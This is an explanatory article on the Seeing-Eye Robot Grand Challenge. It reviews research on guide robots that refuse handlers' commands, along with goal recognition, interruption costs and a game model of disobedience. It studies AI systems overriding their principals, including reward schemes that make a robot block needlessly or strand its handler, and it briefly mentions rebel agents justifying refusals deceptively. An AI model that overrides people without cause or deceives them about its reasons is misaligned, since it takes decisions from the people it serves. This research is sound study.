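# Reuth Mirsky and Peter Stone's Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge

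## The proposal: a robot that knows when to disobey its handler

The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge is the open research problem in robotics and artificial intelligence of building a robot that can lead a blind or visually impaired person at least as well as a guide dog does. It is named after a six-page conference paper in which Mirsky and Stone (2021) asked whether researchers could design and build a service robot to "replace or surpass the functionalities of a seeing-eye dog".

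Reuth Mirsky was then a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Texas at Austin, with a doctorate on plan recognition, or inferring how someone intends to reach a goal. Peter Stone worked at the same university and was also executive director of Sony AI America. They presented the paper in May 2021 at the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS). It was part of the Blue Sky Ideas track, which takes long-range proposals rather than finished results, so it does not present a working robot or an experiment.

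Mirsky and Stone were interested in guide dogs because trainers teach them intelligent disobedience, which means refusing a command that would put the handler, the person holding the harness, in danger. They argued that a robot that looks after people must understand what those people are trying to do and sometimes refuse their commands on that basis. Researchers on care robots had mostly assumed that a good robot is obedient and predictable. Mirsky and Stone offered the guide robot as a test case for automated care in general.

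The practical reason for building the robot is a shortage of guide dogs. By Mirsky and Stone's figures, for which they cite no source, more than a million people in the United States were blind in 2021, millions more had severe visual impairments, and only about 2% of blind people worked with a guide dog. They write that breeding, raising, training and placing one dog cost over $50,000 and took up to two years, and that the dog then worked for less than ten years. Other sources roughly agree. *Towards Robotic Companions* (Hwang, Jung and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost at about $40,000, and The Seeing Eye's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives an average working life of seven or eight years. (The Seeing Eye is a New Jersey school whose name is a trademark; "guide dog" is the generic term.) Mirsky and Stone's forecast is less reliable. They expected the affected population to grow fivefold in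 thirty years, while Hwang and colleagues expect the American figure to double by mid-century.

The handler usually doesn't pay the $50,000. The Seeing Eye charges $150 for a first visit, including the dog, and private donors cover the rest, so the cost probably limits how many dogs a school can produce more than who can afford one. The handler does pay for upkeep, which Hwang and colleagues estimate at about $1,000 a year, and has to walk the dog every day in all weathers.

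### How a handler and a guide dog share the work

Hwang and colleagues interviewed 23 handlers and five trainers, and describe how handler and dog divide the work. The handler keeps track of where they are and decides where to turn (orientation), while the dog gets them both along the pavement without hitting or falling into anything (mobility). The handler walks on the dog's right, beside its hindquarters, holding a rigid harness handle and giving commands such as "forward", "left" and "right". Through the handle, the handler feels the dog respond by pulling, turning or stopping.

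At a road, the handler lines up with the kerb, listens until the traffic is running parallel to the crossing, and says "forward". The dog watches for cars that turn across the pair's path or run the light. According to Guiding Eyes' *Guide Work Basics and Troubleshooting*, it is especially important at crossings that the dog moves first, because it may need to override the command and loses the chance if the handler has already stepped off the kerb. The commands that The Seeing Eye's *Seeing Eye Dogs* lists for refusal also include one to step off a subway platform when no train is there.

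Guide dogs need regular practice to keep refusing unsafe commands. In *Traffic Awareness and Safety* (2023), the guide dog school Pilot Dogs gives handlers an exercise to do on each walk. The handler waits at a quiet side road until a car approaches on the near side, then says "forward" just before the car pulls across. The dog should disobey, and the handler praises it gently when it does. If the dog starts to move, the handler checks it with "No, watch!" A handler who habitually rushes the dog into the street teaches it that people want instant obedience. The school acknowledges that dogs do not know what a vehicle can do to them, so a correct response "can never be guaranteed".

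The command in Mirsky and Stone's example is "hop up", which schools also spell "hup up" or "hopp-up". In Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Guide Dog Class Lecture* on guidework, "forward" starts the pair moving and "hopp-up" resumes work they have already begun. Handlers use it to bring the dog closer to a step or kerb just out of reach, to regain its attention, or to speed it up. Guiding Eyes' *Vocabulary of a Guide Dog* (2023) defines it in nearly the same way. Mirsky and Stone describe it more harshly, as the common way to coerce a dog into moving on. A handler who says it at a kerb usually knows that the dog has stopped but wants to go anyway, so it is harder for the dog to refuse than the first "forward".

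Handlers are sometimes right to insist that a dog go on. One woman who grew up in New York told Hwang and colleagues that subway stairways often come down so close to the track that her dog considers it unsafe to walk past them. She urges the dog on anyway, against her school's teaching, because she knows the stations. But a trainer described a former client whose mistake was fatal. She heard a train, thought it was hers, and told her dog to board, but no train was there and she fell to her death. Neither dog could explain itself. When a dog stops, its handler has to find out why, often by feeling around with a hand or foot.

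### From Asimov's second law to a robot with the last word

Mirsky and Stone start their argument from the three laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* stories. The first law forbids a robot to injure a person or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey people's orders unless they conflict with the first. The third requires it to protect itself unless doing so conflicts with the other two. Mirsky and Stone say that engineers already enforce the first law with hard constraints, which are fixed limits on what the machine can do, and that work on the second law has mostly tried to improve how robots understand instructions within those limits.

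The neglected part of Asimov's second law is its exception to obedience, which already requires a robot to refuse an order to walk into traffic. Mirsky and Stone argued that robots in 2021 did not understand context well enough to notice when an order conflicted with the person's welfare. They add a subtler case, in which the instruction poorly describes the outcome the person wants. They treat both as examples of the value alignment problem, which is how to get a machine to pursue what people want and not just what they literally asked for.

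Murphy and Woods (2009) proposed a more cautious option in *Beyond Asimov*. They thought the three laws were unworkable because real robots could not reliably recognise people, read their intentions or follow open-ended conversation. The objection about conversation is now outdated, but their objection about responsibility still holds. Asimov's laws treat the robot as the responsible party, but legally a robot is a product, and after an accident people look for whoever built it, instructed it or failed to stop it. Murphy and Woods replaced the second law with "A robot must respond to humans as appropriate for their roles." Such a robot might ignore a hacker, or ask someone who exceeds their authority to have a superior confirm the order.

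Mirsky and Stone call this pragmatic given existing technology, but reject it as a long-term aim because it lets designers avoid the hard problem of making the robot work out what a dangerous instruction means or where it would lead. That objection seems fair for a guide robot, since the handler's role carries full authority to say "forward" even when a van is coming round the corner. But Murphy and Woods also allow for roles in which a machine overrules its operator when there is very little time to react, such as flight software whose protective commands a pilot may not override. Their designers would identify those situations beforehand, whereas Mirsky and Stone want the robot to work out on the spot that it should refuse.

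They also want the robot to be able to act on that refusal physically. Robotic guides were not new. Tachi and Komoriya, in *Guide Dog Robot MELDOG*, date their concept to 1975, and from 1977 they ran a six-year Japanese government project that produced four generations of prototype. They also worked on signalling between robot and person, including by electrical stimulation of the skin. Mirsky and Stone credit the pair with the first robotic guide dog and with an early form of intelligent disobedience for avoiding obstacles. They also list augmented canes, walkers, smartphone guides and augmented-reality wearables, and object that all these devices, MELDOG included, can provide guidance but cannot physically enforce a decision when the handler is in danger.

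Mirsky and Stone therefore call for "an active guide which can have the last word" in specific, hazardous situations. Their argument for this is brief, but the crossing example supports it. A handler who says "hop up" has already overruled one sign of trouble and could overrule a spoken warning too. A robot that leads by force also needs very manoeuvrable and robust hardware. Otherwise, they write, it will "replace a visual impairment with a mobility impairment".

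The published paper narrows the challenge in two passages that are missing from the copy Mirsky and Stone posted on their university's website. One limits the challenge to decision making, "the robot's brains, not its eyes, ears, or body". A robot with superb hearing for quiet electric cars would be valuable, but it would not be progress on the challenge as they define it. The other passage excludes hard safety constraints. A smart wheelchair that will not drive into a wall restricts its user, but this does not count as intelligent disobedience because it takes no reasoning about the user's goal. The website copy's example of a machine rightly doing the opposite of what a person tells it is a car that brakes while the driver presses the accelerator. The published paper drops this example, which would have conflicted with the new exclusion because the car can brake without reasoning about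 where the driver is going.

The exclusion may apply to guide dogs too. If Pilot Dogs is right that dogs do not understand the danger of vehicles, then a dog that stops for a car because people have praised it for stopping may be closer to the wheelchair than to the robot that Mirsky and Stone have in mind. A robot could also handle the first half of their crossing example with a fixed rule against stepping in front of moving cars. Reasoning about the goal becomes useful only once the robot has stopped and must decide what to do next.

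### The five steps at the kerb

In Mirsky and Stone's example, a handler wants to cross a road and has not noticed an approaching car. The robot should refuse to go, even when the handler insists by saying "hop up". They break the refusal into five steps that the robot must be able to carry out, and suggest how to measure each.

| Step | What the robot must settle at the kerb | Proposed measure |
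|---|---|---|
| Global objectives | Which standing aims apply, here the handler's safety | Accuracy, precision and efficiency |
| Local objectives | Where the handler wants to go | The same, plus the handler's own impressions |
| Plan recognition | Which of the nearby crossings the handler means to use | Correct recognition in new surroundings; telling rival explanations apart |
| Consistency check | Whether going forward now conflicts with the objectives | Conflicts caught efficiently and in time; share of conflicts resolved without disobedience |
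| Mediation | Whether to wait, lead the way to another crossing, or hold the handler back | Safe, efficient and explainable disobedience |

**Global objectives** hold whatever the current command is. Safety matters most in the example, but Mirsky and Stone also include the safety of passers-by, predictable behaviour, social norms and the robot's own needs, such as charging its battery and gathering data to improve itself. To specify and balance these aims, they suggest inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers someone's aims from their behaviour, and they adopt that field's usual measures. The aims can conflict, as when a robot low on charge would save power by taking a shorter but busier crossing. The standard of safety can also be wrong for a particular handler. One handler told Hwang and colleagues that he wanted his dog to stop at every crack and tree root; another had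 retrained hers to stop only for obstacles at least two inches high. An accuracy score is therefore hard to interpret until someone decides whose standard of safety to measure against.

**Local objectives** are what the handler wants now, usually to reach a place, which the command "forward" does not specify. The aim can change mid-walk, so the robot has to keep revising its estimate. Some aims are opportunistic, as a handler may be glad to hear that a bus is pulling in or that a friend is nearby. Dogs can mistake the destination out of habit. Two of the handlers Hwang and colleagues interviewed had dogs that led them to a familiar grocery store when they were going somewhere else, and each had to redirect the dog with a firm "No". A robot can ask where the handler wants to go, and Mirsky and Stone name speech as one way it could surpass a dog. But it can also interrupt too much, so they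 leave open what it should tell the handler and when.

A robot that knows the handler's destination must still work out which route the handler intends to take, a task called **plan recognition**. If two crossings lead to the shop, the robot needs a model of the street and a model of the handler's beliefs about it, known in psychology as a theory of mind, to tell which crossing the handler has in mind. Handlers may also depart from standard technique. One woman with some remaining vision told Hwang and colleagues that at a certain corner she says "left" just before the kerb, to avoid walking all the way up to it. A robot that mistook her approach for the start of a crossing would object to a plan she never had. Mirsky and Stone write that the best recognition algorithms of 2021 were fast enough for real use in closed environments with predefined settings, but could not yet handle open streets.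 When several explanations fit the handler's actions, the robot can interact with the handler to find the right one. Mirsky and Stone's measures for this step are limited to two abilities and do not specify how much error would be tolerable.

The **consistency check** compares the plan with the objectives. At the kerb, moving forward would put the handler in the car's path, which conflicts with a strict global objective, so the plan cannot go ahead. If the conflict is milder, such as when the handler is heading for a crossing that leads away from the shop, the robot should first ask for clarification or explain the mismatch, and look for another solution only if that fails. The percentage of conflicts resolved without disobedience measures how often the robot avoids refusing, which suits a machine meant to serve an adult's own decisions. But it should be reported with a count of accidents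 and near misses, because a robot that gave way to every insistent handler could score very well if the evaluators counted giving way as a resolution. Some conflicts also leave no time for a conversation. If a car is two seconds away, a robot that starts one has failed to catch the conflict in time.

**Mediation** is the robot's response to the conflict. It might stand still until the car has passed or lead the handler to another crossing, but it can choose a sensible crossing only if it has correctly identified the destination. If the handler steps out anyway, the robot needs enough force to stop them without hurting them. Mirsky and Stone suggest impedance control, a technique for regulating how much a machine yields to a push, with settings adjusted to the individual. They also want the response to suit the situation, since correcting a drift towards the edge of the pavement should be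 gentler than an emergency stop.

The robot must also predict how its action will affect the handler, because always responding to danger by dragging the handler back to the kerb would sometimes make things worse. In its lecture on traffic encounters, Guide Dogs for the Blind lists stopping, backing up, keeping pace and speeding up as appropriate responses to a car, depending on the dog and the situation. Backing up can turn handlers off their line of travel, so they may have to check their direction before going on. In its lecture on street crossings, the school tells handlers who are more than a couple of strides into the road that they should generally carry on, because a driver may be expecting them to.

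Mirsky and Stone offer these measures as a starting point for a future standard evaluation. They don't specify a pass mark or a test course, so anyone claiming that a robot has met the challenge will have to argue it step by step.

### Further aims

Mirsky and Stone also hope the robot will cost significantly less than raising and training a dog. Hwang and colleagues found four-legged robots on sale for under $2,000, though these cannot guide anyone as sold. Companionship is not the main purpose of the robot or of a guide dog, but people still grow attached to their dogs, so Mirsky and Stone see a chance to study how a robot's usefulness and its social behaviour affect each other.

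Rehabilitation is another aim. Diabetes, the leading cause of blindness in American adults, can also cause other health problems that affect movement. Some handlers steady themselves by resting a leg against the dog. A robot could provide the same support and vary it over time. A 78-year-old handler told Hwang and colleagues that she would like to be able to lean on a robot as her balance declines.

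Cities and handlers could also take on part of the robot's burden. Cities could install Bluetooth beacons that help it locate itself without expensive sensors, and handlers could learn how it behaves, as they already do with a new dog over about two weeks. In *The Seeing-eye Robot Grand Challenge*, a seminar talk given three months after the paper, Mirsky (2021) included teaching one's teammates among the challenge's research problems.

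Mirsky and Stone discuss accountability in one paragraph and offer no solution. They write that a care system should respect the autonomy of the person it serves, and that intelligent disobedience may conflict with that. Handlers of dogs tend to take responsibility themselves. One told Hwang and colleagues that when a drunk driver hit her, it was partly her own fault and not her dog's. Designers who give a robot the power to override a person become answerable for what follows, and Mirsky and Stone conclude that someone must define the robot's morals more precisely than Asimov's rules do. This moves them back towards the view of Murphy and Woods, who had placed responsibility for a robot's safety with the people who develop, deploy and operate it.

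## Recognising the handler's goal and choosing when to speak

In *Bad AI, Good AI*, a talk at the 2025 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Mirsky presented a study on each of three problems from the grand challenge: working out what someone else is trying to do, choosing when to interrupt them, and acting while physically attached to them. None of the studies involved a guide robot or a street, so they count as progress on the challenge only as far as the skills carry over.

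### Learning each destination in advance

A goal recognition program takes a list of candidate goals and a sequence of someone's actions, and picks the goal that best explains the actions. The classic method, which Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner published in 2009 and 2010, uses planning software to find the best way to reach each goal, then checks which of those plans fits the actions. In *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi criticised such methods for two reasons. First, an expert must write down by hand what every action requires and does, and these models are often incomplete, so unexpected actions cause errors. Second, the program may have to run the planner many times while the person is already moving.

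Amado and colleagues do most of the computation beforehand. For each candidate goal, their program practises reaching it by trial and error, with a reward of 100 for arriving and nothing otherwise. This produces a table, called a Q-function, that estimates how much future reward each action would bring in each situation if that were the goal. Reward loses a tenth of its value with each step of delay, so direct routes score higher. The program practises only 500 times per goal and can still be rather bad at reaching it, but the table only has to show which actions make sense for which goal.

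The program then compares the observed actions with each table and picks the closest match. Amado and colleagues tried three ways of scoring the match:

- MaxUtil adds up the values that the table gives to the observed actions.
- KL-divergence turns the table into a policy, meaning a probability for each action in each situation, and measures how far the policy is from what the person did.
- Divergence Point finds the first action to which the policy gives a probability of 10% or less. The later it comes, the better the match.

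When a handler turns left at the bakery, the scores shift towards the pharmacy if "left" has a high value in the pharmacy's table and a low value in the station's.

They tested the program on three simulated tasks: stacking blocks, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and moving across a grid. Each task had ten problems, each with four candidate goals chosen to be close together. They made 210 test cases by hiding some actions or adding mistaken ones. With every action visible, KL-divergence found the right goal every time. With only 10% visible, about one action per problem, it still found the right goal in eight or nine problems out of ten. The Ramírez and Geffner method included the right goal at least as often, but usually tied it with wrong ones, so only 25% to 42% of the goals it returned were right.

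This is a smaller gain for a guide robot than it looks, because a robot that finds a tie can at least recognise that it doesn't know the goal, and ask. The older method also did better on the grid, the task most like walking, when the simulated traveller took a short detour. It averaged an F-score of 0.77, against 0.70 for the best of the new scores. (An F-score combines the share of the right goals that a program finds with the share of the goals it names that are right; 1 is perfect.) The paper nevertheless describes the new method as superior in noisy conditions. The tests also hid actions chosen at random from the whole route, so the program sometimes saw a step near the end, whereas a robot setting off with its handler sees only the beginning.

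### Habits, new shops and new streets

The tables describe an efficient traveller, but people also follow habits. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, give the example of someone who walks either to a grocery store in the north-east or to work in the south-east. Two routes to the store are equally short, but this person always takes the one through a park to the north. If they leave home heading east, they are almost certainly going to work. A recogniser based only on shortest routes assigns both destinations the same probability.

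They rebuilt this case on a small grid and gave the recognisers the first 20% to 40% of each walk. The 2022 method got F-scores of about 0.3 to 0.5, which is roughly chance with two goals. Their new method, GRAIL, learns a policy for each goal by imitating recorded walks, and it scored 1, the maximum. However, the simulated walker's habit was easy to learn because it never varied. GRAIL also did better when the walker made pointless turns. With six goals and 30% of the walk visible, its simplest version scored 0.84 and the 2022 method scored 0.57. The 2022 method still scored slightly higher with two or four goals when the walker was perfectly efficient and very little of the walk was visible.

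Imitation suits a guide robot well because it walks with the same person every day. On the grid, seven recorded walks per goal were enough. In this way, a robot could learn the habit of the woman who says "left" just before the kerb. But this requires a detailed record of where a blind person goes. Elhadad and colleagues say that such systems should keep as little of this data as possible and let people contest or override the goals attributed to them.

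GRAIL still needs a fixed list of goals and recordings for each one, so it can't help on the first trip to a new dentist. In *General Dynamic Goal Recognition*, Elhadad and Mirsky (2025) define a version of the problem in which both the goals and the surroundings keep changing. Their first solution is to train one policy that takes the goal as an input, instead of a separate policy for each goal. In a simulated maze of four rooms, this policy needed about 2 million training updates to learn to reach any point well. A policy for one fixed goal needed about 300,000 updates in one run and had still not learned after 2 million in another. The paper reports how well the policies reached goals, but not how well they recognised anyone else's.

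In the successor paper, *General Dynamic Goal Recognition using Goal-Conditioned and Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Elhadad, Morrissey and Mirsky (2026) trained a single policy for a simulated robot arm and then tested it on goals it had not specifically practised. It picked the right goal out of four every time, with only 10% of the movement visible and no retraining. For unfamiliar surroundings, they used meta-learning, training the system on many mazes so that it adapts quickly to a new one. With 1% of the path visible in a new maze, this version scored 0.90, while a rival that learned each goal from scratch scored 0.40 after twice as much training on the goals. Recognition took about 0.13 seconds in their grid test, compared with two seconds for the Ramírez and Geffner method.

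All of this happened in simulators, where the system could practise without limit. The version for new mazes also had to practise each new goal before recognising it. A guide robot that used the same method would need a working simulation of a neighbourhood before its handler first went there, a demanding requirement for a robot meant for open streets.

### Can language models read people's plans?

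In 2021 Mirsky and Stone called recognising teammates' plans one of the biggest areas in which "natural intelligence still surpasses AI". Large language models might change that, since they already contain a good deal of information about what people do and why, and don't need separate training for each goal.

In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested four models on standard goal recognition problems, with no examples or extra training. They compared the models with a classical program that counts how many of the necessary steps towards each goal the person has already taken. OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B did best. With every action visible, its answer included the right goal in 96.9% of problems, close to the classical program's 98.8%. With a tenth of the actions visible, it outscored the classical program by 67.3% to 44.8%,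 but mainly because it named about five goals per problem, while the classical program named one or two. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time of the tests, improved from 47% to 79% as more actions were visible. The older GPT-4o stayed at about 44% regardless of how many were visible. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that the models have enough knowledge of the tasks but are often bad at updating on new evidence. They did not test people on the same problems.

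*Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models infer what a wearer of smart glasses wants from video, sound and other records. People score 93% and the best model 84% when choosing the goal from a list, according to *Embodied AI Agents* (2025). When models had to state the goal themselves, they produced a relevant one only 55% of the time. The second task is closer to a guide robot's situation, because the robot isn't given a list of possible goals.

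A guide robot must also keep track of what the handler doesn't know, for example that a car is coming. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine leading models on the Director Task, in which the right answer depends on what another person can see. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models answered from their own viewpoint in 78% of trials, as young children tend to. Reasoning fixed this for several of the models, but a robot at a kerb may not have time for it.

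So the 2021 statement still seems right, though by a smaller margin than when Mirsky and Stone made it. Scores like these go out of date within months, but a more lasting problem is that none of the tests involved a pedestrian on a real street.

### What a question costs

A robot that can't tell where its handler is going can ask. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) treats such questions as a mild form of disobedience, because the robot questions the instruction instead of simply carrying it out.

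Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming*, tried to measure how much such questions burden the person answering. Thirty participants aged 18 to 22 each memorised ten words and walked to one of four stations in an eight-metre-square area, where they wrote the words down. Each station required a different coloured pen, which a wheeled robot fetched. On the way, the robot asked where they were going. A hidden operator drove the robot, which brought the right pen whatever the participant answered.

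Each participant did one control round without a question and then 15 rounds with one, in random order. The researchers varied three things:

- **Timing:** the robot asked at the start of the walk or in the middle.
- **Content:** it named a station and asked if the person was going there, asked about a single shape on the station's sign, or simply asked "What station are you going to?"
- **Proximity:** it asked from 1.2, 3, 4.2 or 5 metres away.

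The questions hardly affected memory. Participants recalled about 75% of the words with or without the questions, and the only significant difference was that they wrote down slightly more wrong words when the robot asked from 5 metres. But they rated the robot as less helpful whenever it asked a question, though often by less than one point on a five-point scale. They found it significantly more distracting only when it asked from 5 metres or asked the open question. Timing made no significant difference to distraction.

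Mirsky's talk summarises this as a fall in perceived helpfulness with no objective decline in team performance. That is a generous reading, since the study measured performance only by how well people remembered words. The questions also couldn't help, because the robot always fetched the right pen. People have some reason to call a robot less helpful when it asks pointless questions, and they might be more forgiving of a question that saved them a wrong turn. The control round always came first, too, when participants were fresh. Mannem and colleagues acknowledge this ordering problem and leave measuring the benefit of a question to other work.

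The effect of distance hardly matters for a guide robot, because the handler is holding its harness. The result about wording is more useful. "Are you going to the pharmacy?" is probably a better question than "Where are you going?" if the robot has a good guess.

### When to ask: an illustration

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, combines the two lines of research. Suppose a handler is equally likely to be going to the pharmacy or the station, then makes a turn that is four times as likely if they are going to the pharmacy. The odds are now four to one, or 80%, that they are going to the pharmacy. Taking the wrong route would waste 10 minutes, while the annoyance and distraction of a question would be as bad as losing 1 minute.

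| | Confidence in the pharmacy | Expected loss from not asking | Cost of asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one turn | 80% | 0.20 × 10 = 2 minutes | 1 minute | Ask |
| After a second such turn | 94% | 0.06 × 10 = about 0.6 minutes | 1 minute | Stay silent |

The second turn multiplies the odds by four again, to sixteen to one, or about 94%. With these delays, the robot should ask whenever it is less than 90% sure. If a wrong route wasted 20 minutes, the threshold would rise to 95% and the robot should still ask after the second turn.

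The robot needs a source for the numbers in this calculation. "Four times likelier" has to be true of this handler, and the park example shows how badly a robot can misjudge this by assuming that people take the shortest route. The second turn also has to be new evidence. If the first turn led into a street whose only exit is the second turn, the robot has learned nothing more and should still be 80% sure. Most of the recognisers described above are built to pick the best match and do not give a probability that the robot could safely use here. Elhadad and colleagues list reliable probabilities as future work for GRAIL. Gusmão and colleagues found that language models were overconfident when they had seen few actions, which is when a robot ought to ask.

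In the simulations, the program watches someone who moves independently of it, but on a street the handler and guide robot steer each other. If the pair drift left, the handler may be heading for the pharmacy or the robot may have just avoided a bin, so the robot has to discount its own influence before treating the drift as evidence of the handler's goal. But handlers normally decide where to turn and say so aloud, which gives the robot better evidence than most of the simulated recognisers had. The robot may only need to guess the destination to suggest another route.

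A question will also be more disruptive at some points on the route than at others. Mannem's participants were trying to remember words, but a handler at a kerb is listening for cars, and a robot that talks over the traffic could put them in danger. No one in these studies measured that risk. Asking well before the kerb would make sense, and the finding that timing made little difference suggests that an early question would be no more annoying than a late one.

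### Judging what the handler's body can do

Even a robot that knows the destination has to know how its handler moves before it pulls them back or blocks their way. Mirsky presented a 2022 study by Ghonasgi, Mirsky and colleagues in connection with this problem. The researchers studied people using an exoskeleton, a wearable mechanical frame, and developed measures of how the joint movement of person and machine changes as the person learns, including which patterns of movement are associated with success. A guide robot could use similar measures to notice that a handler's balance is getting worse, and pull more gently. But a robot can sense much less about someone's movements through a harness handle than through an exoskeleton, and the study examined how people learn to move with a machine, not how they react when one suddenly stops them.

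## Deciding when to refuse, and who has the last word

Once a guide robot has a fair idea of where its handler is going and has noticed a hazard on the way, it has to obey or refuse the handler's command. Hornig and Mirsky (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, reduced this choice to a game small enough to solve on paper. Its simple solution shows what can go wrong when a robot is rewarded only for safety. Researchers who agree that robots should sometimes refuse commands still disagree about how much risk is too much and who should decide that, and the game doesn't settle either question.

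### The Intelligent Disobedience Game

The game has a leader, who stands for the handler, and a follower, who stands for the guide. On each turn the leader proposes an action and the follower either obeys or blocks it. If the follower obeys, the pair move on to a new situation. If it blocks, they stay where they are. (Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, meaning that one player moves first and the other sees the move before responding.)

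An action can reach the goal, harm the leader, or do neither. The follower can tell all three apart. The leader recognises an action that reaches the goal, but can't tell a harmful action from a harmless step along the way. The game ends when the leader reaches the goal or comes to harm.

| Proposed action | If the follower obeys | If the follower blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | Leader +1, follower 0; game ends | Leader 0, follower −1 |
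| Harms the leader | Leader −1, follower −1; game ends | Leader 0, follower +1 |
| Does neither | Both 0 | Leader 0, follower −1 |

Hornig and Mirsky give two versions of the game. The second, which they wrote for training software by reinforcement learning, is the only one in which the follower loses a point for allowing harm.

In a single turn, the follower does best by blocking every harmful action and obeying everything else. The leader does best by proposing an action that reaches the goal, if there is one, since the follower will obey it. A follower that refused would lose a point, and the leader could propose the same action again until the follower obeyed. When no available action reaches the goal, the leader can try other steps and rely on the follower to block the harmful ones.

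Over many turns, the handler and robot can get stuck in what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap, a set of situations in which no action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads to another situation in the same set. For example, a handler on a traffic island wants to reach a bus stop across the road, where the cars never stop. Walking up and down the island is harmless but brings the handler no closer to the bus stop. If the handler says "forward" ten times and the robot blocks each command, the robot earns 10 points and the handler 0. If the island had a footbridge to the bus stop, the handler would head for it, the robot would obey, and the game would end with 1 point for the handler and 0 for the robot. The robot therefore scores far better when its handler is stranded, and its score on the island has no upper limit because later points count as much as early ones.

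Hornig and Mirsky argue that this doesn't matter if a route to the goal exists, because two optimal players will reach it in finite time. But their argument seems to depend on the leader knowing which steps lead towards the goal. The follower has no reason to keep the leader out of a dead end, because it loses a point for blocking a harmless step, even one that leads there, and once inside it can earn a point for every harmful proposal. The robot could therefore let a handler who doesn't know the area walk into a dead end.

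In the 2025 essay *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky describes almost this situation and says a guide robot ought to object. The handler asks for a turn that is safe in itself, but the route ends at a crossing that the handler can't use safely. The robot should propose a different route while there is still an easy one. In the game, the robot would lose a point for refusing the turn, and it has no way to propose an alternative. Hornig and Mirsky mention letting the follower choose an alternative action as a possible extension.

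### When the robot isn't sure

The follower in the game always knows which actions are harmful. Hornig and Mirsky don't work out what it should do with imperfect sensors, but their rewards imply an answer. Suppose that an action is harmful with probability *p*. Blocking it earns 1 with probability *p* and −1 otherwise, which averages 2*p* − 1. Obeying earns −1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, which averages −*p*. For a single decision, then, the follower should block when 2*p* − 1 is greater than −*p*, which means when *p* is greater than 1/3. (Without the penalty for allowing harm, the threshold would be 1/2.)

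This threshold is far too high for a road. If there were a 20% chance that a car would hit the handler, blocking would average −0.6 and obeying −0.2, so the robot would score better by stepping out. This happens because the rewards penalise a needless stop as much as an injury. If the penalty for an injury is *H* points instead of one, the threshold falls to 1/(*H* + 2). With *H* at 1,000, the robot should refuse whenever the risk is above about 0.1%. But a robot that estimated the risk of an ordinary crossing at 0.5% would then never cross a road.

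So the value of *H* largely determines how often the robot overrules its handler, and nothing in the game sets that value. One handler might accept more needless stops than another.

Sensor errors also make safety traps more dangerous. Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that a faulty follower could eventually obey a harmful command. If a robot misses one hazard in a hundred, and its errors are independent, a handler has about a 10% chance of coming to harm over ten harmful commands and a 63% chance over a hundred. Errors at the same kerb probably aren't independent, but a robot that only waits for the next "hop up" still takes a risk each time.

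Hornig and Mirsky point out that the game also assumes a world that never changes. A command that is harmful once stays harmful, so waiting achieves nothing. On a street, an oncoming car usually passes. That makes permanent traps rarer, but the robot must also judge when the danger is over, a decision the game doesn't include.

### Does the game's follower disobey intelligently?

Hornig and Mirsky's follower probably doesn't show intelligent disobedience by the 2021 definition. Its best strategy requires no reasoning about the handler's goal, so it amounts to a hard safety constraint, which the challenge excludes. Hornig and Mirsky consider it an advantage that the follower needn't know the goal, because this makes a real system simpler to design. They also say they address only two parts of the 2021 framework, the safety objective and the consistency check.

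Other researchers have tried to preserve the user's goal. *R-HTN* (2026) describes planning software with standing directives that it may not violate. One version stops when it detects that it is violating a directive, while another looks for a different way to carry out the user's task. The second is closer to what a guide robot should do at a blocked crossing.

Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, measured how much it helps to check that the user's task is still possible. They simulated a rescue vehicle on a grid with five victims, one of whom the user had told it to save. It could divert to pick up others, but each victim had a deadline, and a norm forbade entering hazard zones. They ran several decision programs on the same 1,000 random layouts, two of which avoided hazards and diverted for other victims. One of these two programs diverted only if it could still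 reach the assigned victim in time. When crossing a hazard took no extra time, the program with this check completed the assigned rescue in 81% of layouts, compared with 51% for the program without it. It also rescued more people on average, 1.54 compared with 1.36.

A program that obeyed and drove through hazards completed every assigned rescue in that condition, so avoiding hazards prevented about a fifth of them. The comparison makes obedience look better than it was, because the hazards never hurt anyone in the simulation. But it shows why a guide robot's evaluators should count both accidents and the journeys that its refusals prevented. A guide robot could easily use the same check. Before proposing a detour, it would work out whether the handler could still get to the dentist on time.

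### Rejected commands and rebel agents

Research on robots that refuse commands is older than the grand challenge. In *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (2015), Briggs and Scheutz built a mechanism that let a robot reject an instruction and explain why. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026), Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues summarise it as a chain of five tests. The robot must know how to do what the person asks, be physically capable of it, be able to do it now, be obliged by its role to do it, and break no norm by doing it. If a handler says "forward" as a van comes round the corner, the command fails only the last test.

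Mirsky describes intelligent disobedience as broader in scope than this earlier work. A robot rejecting a command judges a single instruction, while a robot using intelligent disobedience also considers the plan behind it, as in the example of the safe turn towards an unsafe crossing. The difference is one of degree, since Mirsky acknowledges that Briggs and Scheutz already considered competing goals and the consequences of complying.

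*AI Rebel Agents* (Coman and Aha, 2018) has a much broader scope. Its rebel agents can oppose the goals or plans that people assign them, or even the general attitudes and behaviour of others. They may do so for safety or ethics, but also to get a task right or offer a different point of view. The paper also considers the social side of refusal, including an agent's ability to justify its rebellion with an alternative account of events, "either sincerely or deceptively". A guide robot should be capable only of sincere justification, because its handler often can't check whether there really is a hole in the pavement.

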